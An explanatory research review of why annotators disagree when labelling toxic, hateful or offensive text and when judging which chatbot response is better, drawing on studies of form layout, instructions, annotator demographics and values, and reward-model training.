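In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) recorded in unusual detail which items stayed unclear. They labelled 1,954 English and Spanish clips, each two to eight seconds long. For each language, three team members listened to every clip and answered "Does the audio contain toxicity?" with yes, no or cannot say. They defined toxicity as language "typically considered offensive, threatening or harmful".

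At this first stage the three annotators, who all had native-level command of the language, were unanimous on 66% of the clips. On 32% two agreed against the third, and on 2% all three gave different answers. They were unanimous about 85% of the time when correcting the automatic transcripts, so they sometimes disagreed even about which words the speaker had used.

Each annotator then went through the majority answers and flagged any that seemed wrong. Only 7% of the clips needed further discussion, so in most split cases the outvoted annotator did not flag the majority answer. Many of those first votes were presumably slips or close calls. Colleagues who have to finish a dataset together may also defer to each other more readily than strangers would.

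After the discussion, 48 clips still had no yes-or-no answer. The annotators agreed that nobody could tell on 40 of them, and they could not reach a consensus on the other 8. In one clip, the speaker announces a talk and then swears at the listeners, possibly in jest. In another, the speaker uses a racial slur that might be reclaimed, but the annotators had instructions not to guess anyone's identity. A Spanish clip translates as "But if I defeat him and kill him, then you will be our servants". This would be alarming as a threat, but it closely matches Goliath's challenge in the Bible, and many of the clips came from sermons and scripture readings.

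These 48 clips are weak evidence that some ambiguity can't be removed. The recordings presumably continued before and after each clip, and Bell and colleagues think the short extracts probably inflated the number of "cannot say" answers. They also chose to ban guessing identity. They found that many clips became clearer when the group went back to the audio, which suggests that datasets of written comments lack information that tone of voice would supply.

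There is also a limit to how much disagreement textual ambiguity can explain. The annotators disagreed at first on about a third of the clips, but only 2.5% were still unresolved at the end. Annotators can also know what a text is and still be unsure whether the label applies to it. One of the most debated clips was a Bible passage about killing the wicked people of Gibeah, which the annotators recognised but had trouble classifying before they eventually decided it was toxic.

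### What the label means

Annotators may have different thresholds for "hate speech", so *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) proposes leaving the term out of the labelling scheme. In a small pilot, a scheme with several layers of narrower labels appeared to produce higher agreement than a yes-or-no label.

However, splitting the category up creates new boundaries to disagree about. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) reports that annotators sorting 500 pieces of hate speech into types disagreed substantially over where harsh criticism becomes dehumanizing language. "Lawyers are vultures", for example, could be read as either. Annotators also had trouble telling stereotypes from misinformation. The researchers responded by writing detailed definitions and decision rules.

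*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) suggests that low agreement need not come from differences in values. Annotators had a kappa of 0.50 when they sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, but averaged only 0.25 when they decided whether a tweet was a scam. Few people defend scams, so a moral dispute is unlikely to explain the lower figure. More probably, the tweet lacks the facts that would expose a scam, or annotators draw the line between a scam and pushy advertising in different places. Kappa can also be low simply because a category is rare. Adult content scored 0.71, which fits the idea that people agree more easily when the evidence is visible in the tweet.

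### Form layout and item order

If annotators had a firm idea of what "hate speech" covers, how the boxes are arranged on the screen should hardly matter. Kern, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) with 3,000 tweets and 917 American crowdworkers. Everyone saw the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

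| Layout of the form | Labels of "offensive" | Labels of "hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

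The share of hate speech labels differed by 6.7 percentage points between the two most extreme layouts, or about 600 of the 9,000 labels collected in each. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues in which question order alone produced a similar gap. Annotators called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

Effort may account for some of this. A person who has ticked one box on a shared screen can feel finished with the tweet, and Kern and colleagues suspect that annotators were tired by the time they went through a batch again. They also compared each tweet's most common label across layouts and found an alpha between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. Layout may not account for all of that disagreement, because they had no second group using the same layout, and two panels of three people would often disagree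 anyway.

Language models can repeat a task on the same form, so variation between repeated runs can be compared with variation between designs, a comparison that was missing for people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of one design and 0.76 between different designs. The team also reanalysed the human labels from 2023. Across the five layouts, the standard deviation in the share of tweets that people labelled was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 points for hate speech. The models varied 1.4 and 1.9 times as much, respectively. Asking about both labels together lowered the human rate for offensive language by six points but raised the models' rate by almost three. The logic of the question therefore probably doesn't explain the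 human drop, and habits such as saving clicks are a better guess.

Annotators working on the same dataset normally all use the same form, so its layout can't directly make them disagree with each other. The experiment matters more because it suggests that many tweets lie close to the label's boundary, which annotators have not fixed in their own minds. That supports the case against vague labels, but it fits equally well with the idea that people construct their preferences on the spot.

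Questions asked before the labelling can also influence people's ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 participants first answered questions about their lived experience and 44 did not. Those who answered them gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 against 2.78). The difference was at least as large among people without relevant experience (3.08 against 2.68) as among those with it (3.16 against 2.88), so the questions seem to have done more than bring back memories. Ratings of the same item also varied more in the group that answered the questions. This may be partly because that group had about 20 raters per item against 15, and a larger panel is more likely to include rare answers.

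Unlike layout, item order can lead annotators of the same dataset to disagree even when their standards are identical. Many teams shuffle the items separately for each person, so one annotator may see a borderline joke after ten vicious comments and another may see it after ten harmless ones. An annotator who scored texts for subjectivity for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to score a text lower if it followed several highly subjective ones. That is one person's impression from a different task, but the paper cites Beck and colleagues (2024) for similar order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language.

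### Asking for an opinion or imposing a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that teams should decide what they want labels for before they write instructions. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive instructions, which invite annotators to give their own judgement, as in an opinion survey. A company training software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive instructions, which give annotators a rule to apply whether or not they agree with it.

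What a disagreement means depends on whether the team gave annotators a rule to apply or asked for their opinions. If they were applying a rule, two different labels for the same text show that someone misapplied it or that it doesn't settle the case. If they were giving opinions, both labels may be right, although one could still be a mistake. Röttger and colleagues found that some existing datasets fit neither description. One gave annotators eleven criteria for hate speech, as a rule would, but one of the criteria, whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, called for an opinion.

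In one experiment, 60 crowdworkers in the UK were randomly divided into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
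| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Differences in how common each label was do not explain the rise in kappa. Calculated from the two scores, chance agreement was about 0.67 in the descriptive group and 0.71 in the prescriptive group, so the groups are comparable. The researchers had also deliberately made the task hard by choosing only tweets that had split an earlier panel two to one.

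This result is the best single piece of evidence that the task itself causes much of the disagreement. The groups came from the same pool of workers and read the same tweets. If most of the disagreement had come from inattention, longer instructions shouldn't have removed so much of it, unless they also made people more careful. The tweets must also have been clear enough for workers to apply the criteria in the longer instructions.

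The control group was told only that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members, and it agreed no more than people who were reporting their feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which tweets their members disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. But those views could be about morality or about what "abusive" means, which the definition didn't specify.

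### What agreement under a rule shows

The jump from 0.20 to 0.78 has at least two explanations. One is that the criteria may have removed differences in how people understood "hateful". The descriptive group had no definition of the word and may have meant different things by it, while the prescriptive group shared a detailed one. On this explanation, much of the original disagreement was about what the word meant.

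The other explanation is that annotators set their values aside. If the criteria leave out age, an annotator who finds "I hate boomers" vile will label it as not hate speech. A colleague who thinks it is harmless will agree on the label, but the two will still disagree morally. The prescriptive group's prompt told people to disregard their personal feelings and the control group's did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the detailed criteria from the effect of being told to ignore one's own view.

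A strict rule can even produce agreement without settling what a text means. If a certain slur always counts under the criteria, annotators don't have to decide whether the author is joking. They will give "The queers are late again, typical" the same label even if they imagine quite different authors.

Later projects have not repeated the experiment, but in some of them annotators still disagreed after the team had refined its rules. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators used finished guidelines to label posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample. They settled 21 of these through discussion and improved the guidelines as they did so, which suggests that the finished version had left some questions open. Even with the improved guidelines, they disagreed on another 283 posts, from sets of posts that Bluesky had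 moderated or that resembled moderated ones. Most of the disputes were about rude, intolerant or threatening content.

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) argues that the guidelines aren't to blame for such remaining disagreement, but its evidence doesn't show this. The researchers revised their instructions after a pilot and then had five people label each item. All five gave different labels only about 1% of the time, and the researchers reason that unclear guidelines would have scattered the answers much more. However, a guideline that people can read in two ways would typically split five annotators three to two or four to one, and would almost never produce five different labels.

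Rewriting a guideline can also decide a moral question while appearing only to clarify a word. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) mentions a policy against "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether it covers quotations used for teaching. Whoever clarifies the policy has to weigh education against readers' discomfort. The annotators will then agree because that person has settled the question for them.

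Oesterling and colleagues try to infer each annotator's working rule from the labels alone. Their method marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fits a simple model of which concepts lead a given annotator to answer "unsafe". This can reveal that two annotators treat mentions of weapons differently, but not whether they understood the instructions differently or care about different things, since either would produce the same pattern in their labels.

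Asking the same people both questions about the same posts would give more direct evidence. If they agreed when applying the criteria but their personal answers were as divided as before, they had set aside either their values or their private definitions of "hateful" to apply the criteria. Asking them to explain their personal answers might then show which. Röttger and colleagues gave each question to a different group, so their data cannot show what people in the prescriptive group personally thought of the posts they labelled.

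## The case that annotators' identities and beliefs drive disagreement

Several studies have found that labels vary with annotators' politics, in patterns such as conservatives rating one kind of post as less toxic than liberals do and another kind as more toxic. Slips and vague wording alone would not produce these patterns, which support a third explanation, that annotators disagree because their identities and beliefs differ. In its strongest form, this explanation implies that careful work and clear guidelines will not produce agreement unless annotators set aside their own views about what is wrong or hurtful.

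### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) contains some of the most detailed evidence. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran two studies with American crowdworkers and didn't define toxicity for them, because they wanted people's own reactions.

In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black posts without swear words, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were harmless posts in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The other five contained swear words but insulted nobody, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Participants rated how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into one offensiveness score.

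Participants then answered questions about their identity and seven attitudes, which covered racist beliefs, the harm of hate speech, the freedom to say offensive things, tradition, correct English, empathy and altruism. The table shows how strongly each attitude and conservative politics correlated with participants' average ratings. A dash means the researchers found no clear association.

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts, offensive | Anti-Black posts, racist | AAE posts, racist | Vulgar posts, offensive |
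|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Insistence on correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

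A correlation of −0.57 is large for this kind of research. Squaring it gives 0.33, so racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's average racism ratings of the anti-Black posts. Annotators' race mattered much less. Black annotators rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators rated them 3.59, a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1. The two groups did not clearly differ in how racist they rated the posts.

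The second study, which was closer to an ordinary labelling project, had 173 people rate 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Again, people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, especially posts containing a form of the n-word that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

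The most persuasive result is that conservatives gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts but higher ratings to posts in African American English (AAE) than other annotators did. General strictness or a preference for the top of the rating scale cannot explain this, because either would raise an annotator's ratings for both kinds of post.

The largest correlations are harder to interpret because the attitude questions resemble some of the posts. Annotators were asked whether discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States, and one post argues that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Anyone who thinks discrimination is no longer a problem will probably sympathise with the post, and people rarely call a statement racist when they agree with it. This belief is still a source of disagreement, but the correlation does little to explain why people hold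 it.

### African American and LGBTQ annotators

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared labels from three separately recruited pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool labelled each of 25,500 news comments. By design, about two-thirds of the comments mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

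On average the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if the control pool called 10% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ pool would call about 10.4% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly on toxicity. The largest gap was in ratings of threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American pool.

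A small average difference between groups can hide large disagreements that cancel out. The African American and control pools differed by at least one point on the four-point toxicity scale on about 12% of comments, in both directions. One comment suggested that a man was "not brown enough" to be labelled a terrorist. All five control annotators called it toxic, and none of the African American annotators did. Presumably the control annotators took offence at the wording, while the African American annotators saw a criticism of racism. Another comment regretted that a news story didn't mention that the killer was Black and the victims were white. Every African American annotator called it toxic, and none of the control annotators did.

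LGBTQ annotators showed a similar pattern. All five applied the toxic label to a comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, and no control annotator did. But four of the five control annotators labelled "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and no LGBTQ annotator did.

These examples fit the idea that identity changes how people read a comment, but the researchers chose them from the 100 comments with the widest gaps. With only five people per pool, chance can also produce wide gaps. If a comment's ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two random groups of five would differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. To show how much of the 12% comes from identity, the researchers would have needed a second control pool.

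Goyal and colleagues also point out that 71% of the high-disagreement comments mention an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools had identical averages. But two-thirds of the whole dataset mentions an identity, which is close to 71%. The comments with identical averages differ more from the dataset, and many of them were probably remarks that nobody would call toxic.

### Stereotypes and moral concerns

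Annotators' beliefs about a comment's target may matter too. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals, for friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. They then judged whether each of 56 posts about these groups was hate speech. The posts came from the social network Gab, and earlier annotators had disagreed about all of them.

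People found more hate speech in posts about groups they considered intelligent. Each extra point on the eight-point intelligence scale went with 3% more hate speech labels, or about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. Each point also went with 25% lower odds of disagreeing with the other participants. How friendly, helpful and peaceful people considered a group had no clear effect. The posts were deliberately difficult, so stereotypes may matter less for obvious abuse.

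*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings from 4,309 people with good English in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 35 English-language comments, plus five quality checks, and then completed a questionnaire about moral priorities. On a scale from 0 to 4, average offensiveness ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the region around China to 1.19 in Arab countries. The difference was significant for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions.

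Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. The regional differences were smaller in that group but did not disappear, so different understandings of the term probably explain only part of them. Cultural knowledge may also contribute, since fluent English speakers in Cairo or Hanoi may miss references that an American reader would recognise.

The questionnaire gives more direct evidence about values. Its six moral concerns include care, which means wanting to protect others from physical and emotional harm, and purity, which concerns bodily and spiritual contamination. Both partly accounted for the regional differences. Care also mattered within countries, where people who scored a point higher on it than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points.

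The same team released the data as *D3CODE* (2024) and argued that the wide disagreement about offensiveness can be traced to moral values and cultural norms. The results support a weaker claim, because an effect of 0.14 points is real but small. The same study attributed 39.5% of the variation in ratings to differences between individuals, compared with 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region. Most of the difference between two annotators therefore comes from something other than where they live, and the care score captures only a little of it.

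### Small gaps between demographic groups

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, studied a sample of 262 people that matched the American population in sex, age and race. Each person rated about 50 Reddit comments on a scale from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), which produced 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.29. They then used a regression to estimate how ratings of the same comment differed between demographic groups.

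| Comparison | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Black annotators compared with white | +0.29 |
| Hispanic annotators compared with white | −0.30 |
| Asian annotators compared with white | +0.10 |
| Aged 60–64 compared with 25–29 | +0.49 |
| Non-binary annotators compared with men | −0.24 |
| Women compared with men | −0.02 |

Women and men did not differ significantly, and neither did people with different levels of education. The largest gap in the table, between two age groups, is about half a point, so if two people rate a comment 1 and 4, their ages are unlikely to be the main reason.

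Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the comments' original offensiveness scores. White participants' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian participants' averages at about 0.4. They concluded that the original annotators were probably white. But in a sample that mirrors the population, about six of a comment's nine ratings come from white annotators and only about one from a Black annotator. An average of six ratings is more reliable than a single rating, so the correlation for white annotators would be higher even if the groups had identical views.

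### Giving each annotator an individual average

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) raised a more serious problem. The regression gave each comment its own average offensiveness but did not account for some annotators giving higher ratings than others. It therefore treated 50 ratings from one person as if they came from 50 different people.

Suppose a group has only five annotators, and one of them finds almost nothing offensive and gives 50 low ratings. A regression that ignores who gave each rating counts these as 50 independent pieces of evidence that the group is lenient, although they all come from one person. A multilevel model avoids this by estimating an average for each annotator and testing whether these averages differ between groups by more than chance would produce. The effective sample for that test is the 262 annotators, not the 13,036 ratings.

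When Maurer and colleagues repeated the original regression with individual averages added, no demographic effect remained significant, though the estimates hardly moved. The gap between Black and Asian annotators went from 0.18 to 0.19 points, but its standard error, which measures uncertainty, rose from 0.045 to 0.160. The data are now compatible with Black annotators rating comments anywhere from 0.13 points lower than Asian annotators to 0.50 points higher. The reanalysis therefore doesn't show that the groups agree, because 262 people are too few to tell.

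The increase in uncertainty is informative in its own right. When each person gives *m* ratings, ignoring individual averages makes standard errors too small by a factor of roughly

√(1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from lasting differences between annotators' averages. "Remaining" means what is left after the regression allows for the comment and for demographics. The standard errors grew by a factor of about 3.6 and *m* is about 50, which gives a ρ of about 0.24. Roughly a quarter of the variation in how people rate the same comment therefore comes from some annotators being harsher than others across the board.

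This result supports the view that annotators differ from one another, but makes it less likely that demographic groups explain how. The harsher annotators may have stricter morals, or they may use the scale differently, giving a "4" where others would give a "3" for the same judgment. Everyone also rated their comments in one short sitting, so the ratings can't distinguish a lasting trait from a bad mood that day.

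The problem affects only some of the earlier results. Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings for each kind of post in their first study, and allowed for differences between annotators in their second. Their correlations with beliefs are therefore more reliable than the demographic gaps in the Reddit ratings.

### What survived in four datasets

Maurer and colleagues then analysed four datasets of harmful language, adding hundreds of measures of each text's wording, such as the number of slurs or proper names. Their method pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero and keeps only those that clearly differ from zero. This makes false discoveries less likely when a model has hundreds of possible effects, but it can also discard small real effects.

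No demographic trait had a clear effect on its own in the Reddit ratings or in a second dataset of hate speech labels. The remaining effects came mostly from wording, and some came from combinations of wording and annotator traits. In the Reddit data, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In the hate speech data, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among the most conservative annotators, but higher ratings among the most liberal.

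Such combinations can explain why the average gaps are small. If women react more strongly than men to sexual slurs but no differently to anything else, a comparison across all comments will show almost no gap. There was weak evidence in the international data that women gave higher ratings to comments with slurs related to prostitution.

Some of these combinations are probably accidents. In one, Hindu annotators appeared to give lower ratings to texts full of misspellings and slang, but the researchers traced this to which annotators happened to receive those texts. When they split the annotators in the international dataset into two similar groups and analyzed each, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Concern for care was the only annotator trait that had a clear effect by itself in both groups, so it is the moral value with the best-supported link to the labels.

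The fourth dataset contains comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Two annotator variables had clear effects in all three samples that Maurer and colleagues drew from it: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought the site should remove it. The researchers conclude that attitudes to a specific item may account for more of the variation than broad demographic traits do.

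That is true for prediction, but it explains little about why one person finds a comment toxic and another does not. Someone who finds a comment very toxic will usually want it removed, so the two questions measure nearly the same thing. They aren't quite identical, since the link between toxicity and removal varied with how important religion was to the annotator.

### How much variation demographics explain

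In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) found that what datasets record about their annotators explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation in labels across ten datasets. By comparison, demographics, attitudes and habits together explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

These percentages understate the role of annotators in disagreement. They are shares of all the variation in a dataset, and much of that variation exists because some texts are more offensive than others. Two annotators who both rate an insult 5 and a recipe 1 add to the total variation without disagreeing. The last column therefore excludes variation between texts and shows the share of the remaining variation that annotator traits explain.

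| Dataset | Share explained by the text | Share explained by annotator traits | Traits' share of variation within a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, second study | 56.6% | 4.5% | about 10% |
| Pei and Jurgens, offensiveness | 29.0% | 2.9% | about 4% |
| Reddit, Twitter and 4chan comments | 24.3% | 10.6% | about 14% |

The dataset with the lowest figure recorded only demographics, while the other two also recorded attitudes, which suggests that attitudes explain some disagreement that demographics don't. But even these figures leave out some of the effect of annotators' traits, because the regression measured only whether a trait raises or lowers ratings across all texts. In the second study by Sap and colleagues, conservatives rated AAE posts as more racist, while people with racist beliefs, who are often conservative, rated anti-Black posts as less racist. Opposite effects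 like these partly cancel out in such a regression.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. It used a model with a separate average for each tweet and each annotator. The abstract says that demographic factors account for 8% of the variance, but the paper later says that this 8% also includes residual error, meaning variation that the model cannot explain.

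In fact, the 8% appears to be residual error alone. The model reports a variance of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language. In models of yes-or-no labels, statisticians conventionally set the residual variance at 3.29, so the share that comes from the first three is

(33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30) / (33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29) = 0.923

This equals the 92.3% that Mohammadi and colleagues report, and the remaining 7.7% is the residual variance, which is set by convention at 3.29. The 92.3% includes differences between individual annotators, which make up about 13% of the total variance. Demographics do not enter the calculation, so the study does not provide a usable estimate of their share.

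The study is another example of demographic effects shrinking once a model treats annotators as individuals. In a simple regression, every demographic trait was significantly related to the labels. In the multilevel model, only three clear differences remained. Latino annotators, people with only a high school education and residents of Africa were less likely to call a tweet sexist than the reference group of white, university-educated Europeans. The odds for residents of Africa were only 0.06 times as high. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators, although that estimate was uncertain. These two estimates should be read together, because for a Black annotator living in Africa they combine to about 0.3 times the odds of the reference group.

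### Identity as a source of knowledge

Even a reliable difference between groups wouldn't show that they have different values, because one group may lack information that the other has. Goyal and colleagues suggest that control annotators might misjudge a comment about a minority because they may not understand the language its members use among themselves, or may never have experienced such abuse. The first reason is a lack of information, and the second is partly that too.

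An African American annotator reading the comment about the Black killer and the white victims may have seen many such remarks and know that they often insinuate something about Black people in general. A control annotator may read the same comment as a complaint about sloppy reporting. The two annotators would differ in values only if the control annotator understood the insinuation and still found the comment acceptable.

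Knowledge matters even more because the task used the standard definition of toxicity, which asks annotators to predict whether a comment would make people leave the discussion. A gay annotator who reads that homosexuality is a deviation knows that they themselves would leave. Annotators might also interpret the definition differently, disagreeing about whose departure counts.

But an annotator's identity doesn't always predict what they know. In both studies by Sap and colleagues, Black and white annotators rated AAE posts similarly, even though Black annotators are on average more likely to know the dialect. Many of the white annotators may have known it well enough from the internet. Experiments that tell annotators an author's likely dialect or race test this more directly. Annotators from the same group can also disagree, as in-group annotators of reclaimed slurs did when their alphas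 were low.

Disagreements about stereotypes are difficult to classify. "Immigrants are unintelligent" is a false claim about the world, so people who disagree about it have different beliefs. But people may believe such a claim because they already dislike the group, in which case correcting the belief might not change their labels.

### Facts and values in the attitude scales

Sap and colleagues asked annotators some attitude questions about what is true and others about what matters.

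| Scale | What it asks, for example | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of hate speech | whether offensive language encourages discrimination | beliefs about facts |
| Free offensive speech | whether free speech rights matter more than people's feelings | values |
| Racist beliefs | whether discrimination is still a problem, and whether minorities demand too much | facts and values together |
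| Traditionalism | how important obedience and customs are | values |
| Altruism | how important equality and social justice are | values |
| Correct English | whether spelling mistakes are annoying | mostly taste |
| Empathy | whether one can tell how others feel, and whether one feels concern for them | knowledge of others and concern |

Research could help to answer whether offensive language encourages discrimination, but not whether free speech outweighs hurt feelings, since two people could agree on every consequence of a post and still rank the two differently. The two scales don't fully separate factual beliefs from values. "Harmful" is partly a moral word, and the free speech scale includes the statement that there is no such thing as hate speech, which is closer to a dispute about a definition.

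Racist beliefs had the strongest correlation with ratings of anti-Black posts, but the scale that measures them mixes factual and moral beliefs more than the other scales do. One of its statements is that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. Someone could reject it because they think minorities have gained very little, a factual belief, or because they think minorities deserve more, a moral one.

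The other scales are hard to separate because the same people tend to score high or low on several of them. Belief in the harm of hate speech and support for free offensive speech, for example, have a correlation of −0.68. The published correlations allow a rough comparison of these two. Among people with equal support for free speech, belief in harm would still have a correlation of about 0.33 with how racist they rated the anti-Black posts. Among people with equal belief in harm, the correlation between support for free speech and those ratings would shrink from −0.47 to about −0.18. Belief in harm, the more factual of the two scales, seems to predict the ratings better.

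The drop to −0.18 suggests that supporters of free speech gave lower racism ratings largely because they also tended to doubt that such posts hurt anyone. Support for free speech should not in itself affect how racist a post seems, since a person can consider a post deeply racist and still defend the right to publish it, but some annotators may have answered as though the question were whether to allow the post. It is less certain that evidence of harm would change their ratings, because participants answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, and some may have played down the harm because they had just called those posts acceptable.

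## Why annotators disagree about which AI response is better

Differences in taste could explain much of the disagreement about which AI response is better, as with the short and long letters to the landlord, though taste has little effect on hate speech labels. The cause of the disagreement matters because developers use preference labels to shape how a chatbot answers everyone.

### How a reward model treats disagreement

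In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use preference labels to train a reward model, a program that gives any response a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score highly. They use the reward model in place of annotators, who could not rate every response the chatbot produces during training.

A standard reward model gives responses A and B the scores *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>*, and turns the gap between them into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula:

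P(an annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>*)</sup>)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If six annotators out of ten choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.41. The gap is the same whether all ten were nearly undecided or six firmly wanted A and four firmly wanted B. Because the model gives each response a single score, it cannot represent two groups that want different things. As *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out, the method implicitly treats differing answers as noisy estimates of a single true preference. Many teams also take a majority vote before training, which records a six-to-four split as a win for A.

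Newer reward models still use this formula. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models using only this formula, on 26 million pairs of one chosen and one rejected response.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, described a related problem they called hidden context. Preference learning assumes that the reward model receives everything annotators used to make their choices. In practice it usually receives only the prompt and the responses, while an annotator may also rely on a guess about who is asking or a preference for short answers. They addressed this by predicting a range of scores for each response, so that developers can treat a wide range as a sign of missing context.

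Hidden context is hidden from the reward model, but the annotator may know it. The term therefore covers differences in information, values and taste, and finding hidden context does not show which of them caused a disagreement. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the problem is especially important when experts judge computer code.

### Ten causes in two datasets

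Most earlier research on reward models and disagreement used simulated disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* examined real ones in two datasets for which the researchers obtained each annotator's individual answers. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of each response in about 12,000 pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point difference between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

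They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions on only 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, so many of the diverging pairs, particularly in MultiPref, involved a significant preference for one response and a weak preference for the other.

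The researchers listed the causes they found in 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then independently coded another 50 pairs from each. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Alpha, which counted partly overlapping sets as partial agreement, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The last column of the table groups their ten causes under the five used so far.

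| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | a request to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% | reading |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on choosing a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% | mostly taste |
| Format | a numbered list or headed sections about hot pots | 20% | 32% | mostly taste |
| Aesthetic taste | two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% | taste |
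| Complexity | two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% | information or taste |
| Safety | whether to suggest ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% | values or information |
| Capabilities | whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% | reading or information |
| Complying or refusing | ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% | values or information |
| Two kinds of refusal | two replies to a prejudiced question about Latinos | 20% | 0% | values or taste |
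| Mistakes in a response | the wrong algorithm for a number theory problem | 14% | 24% | information or error |

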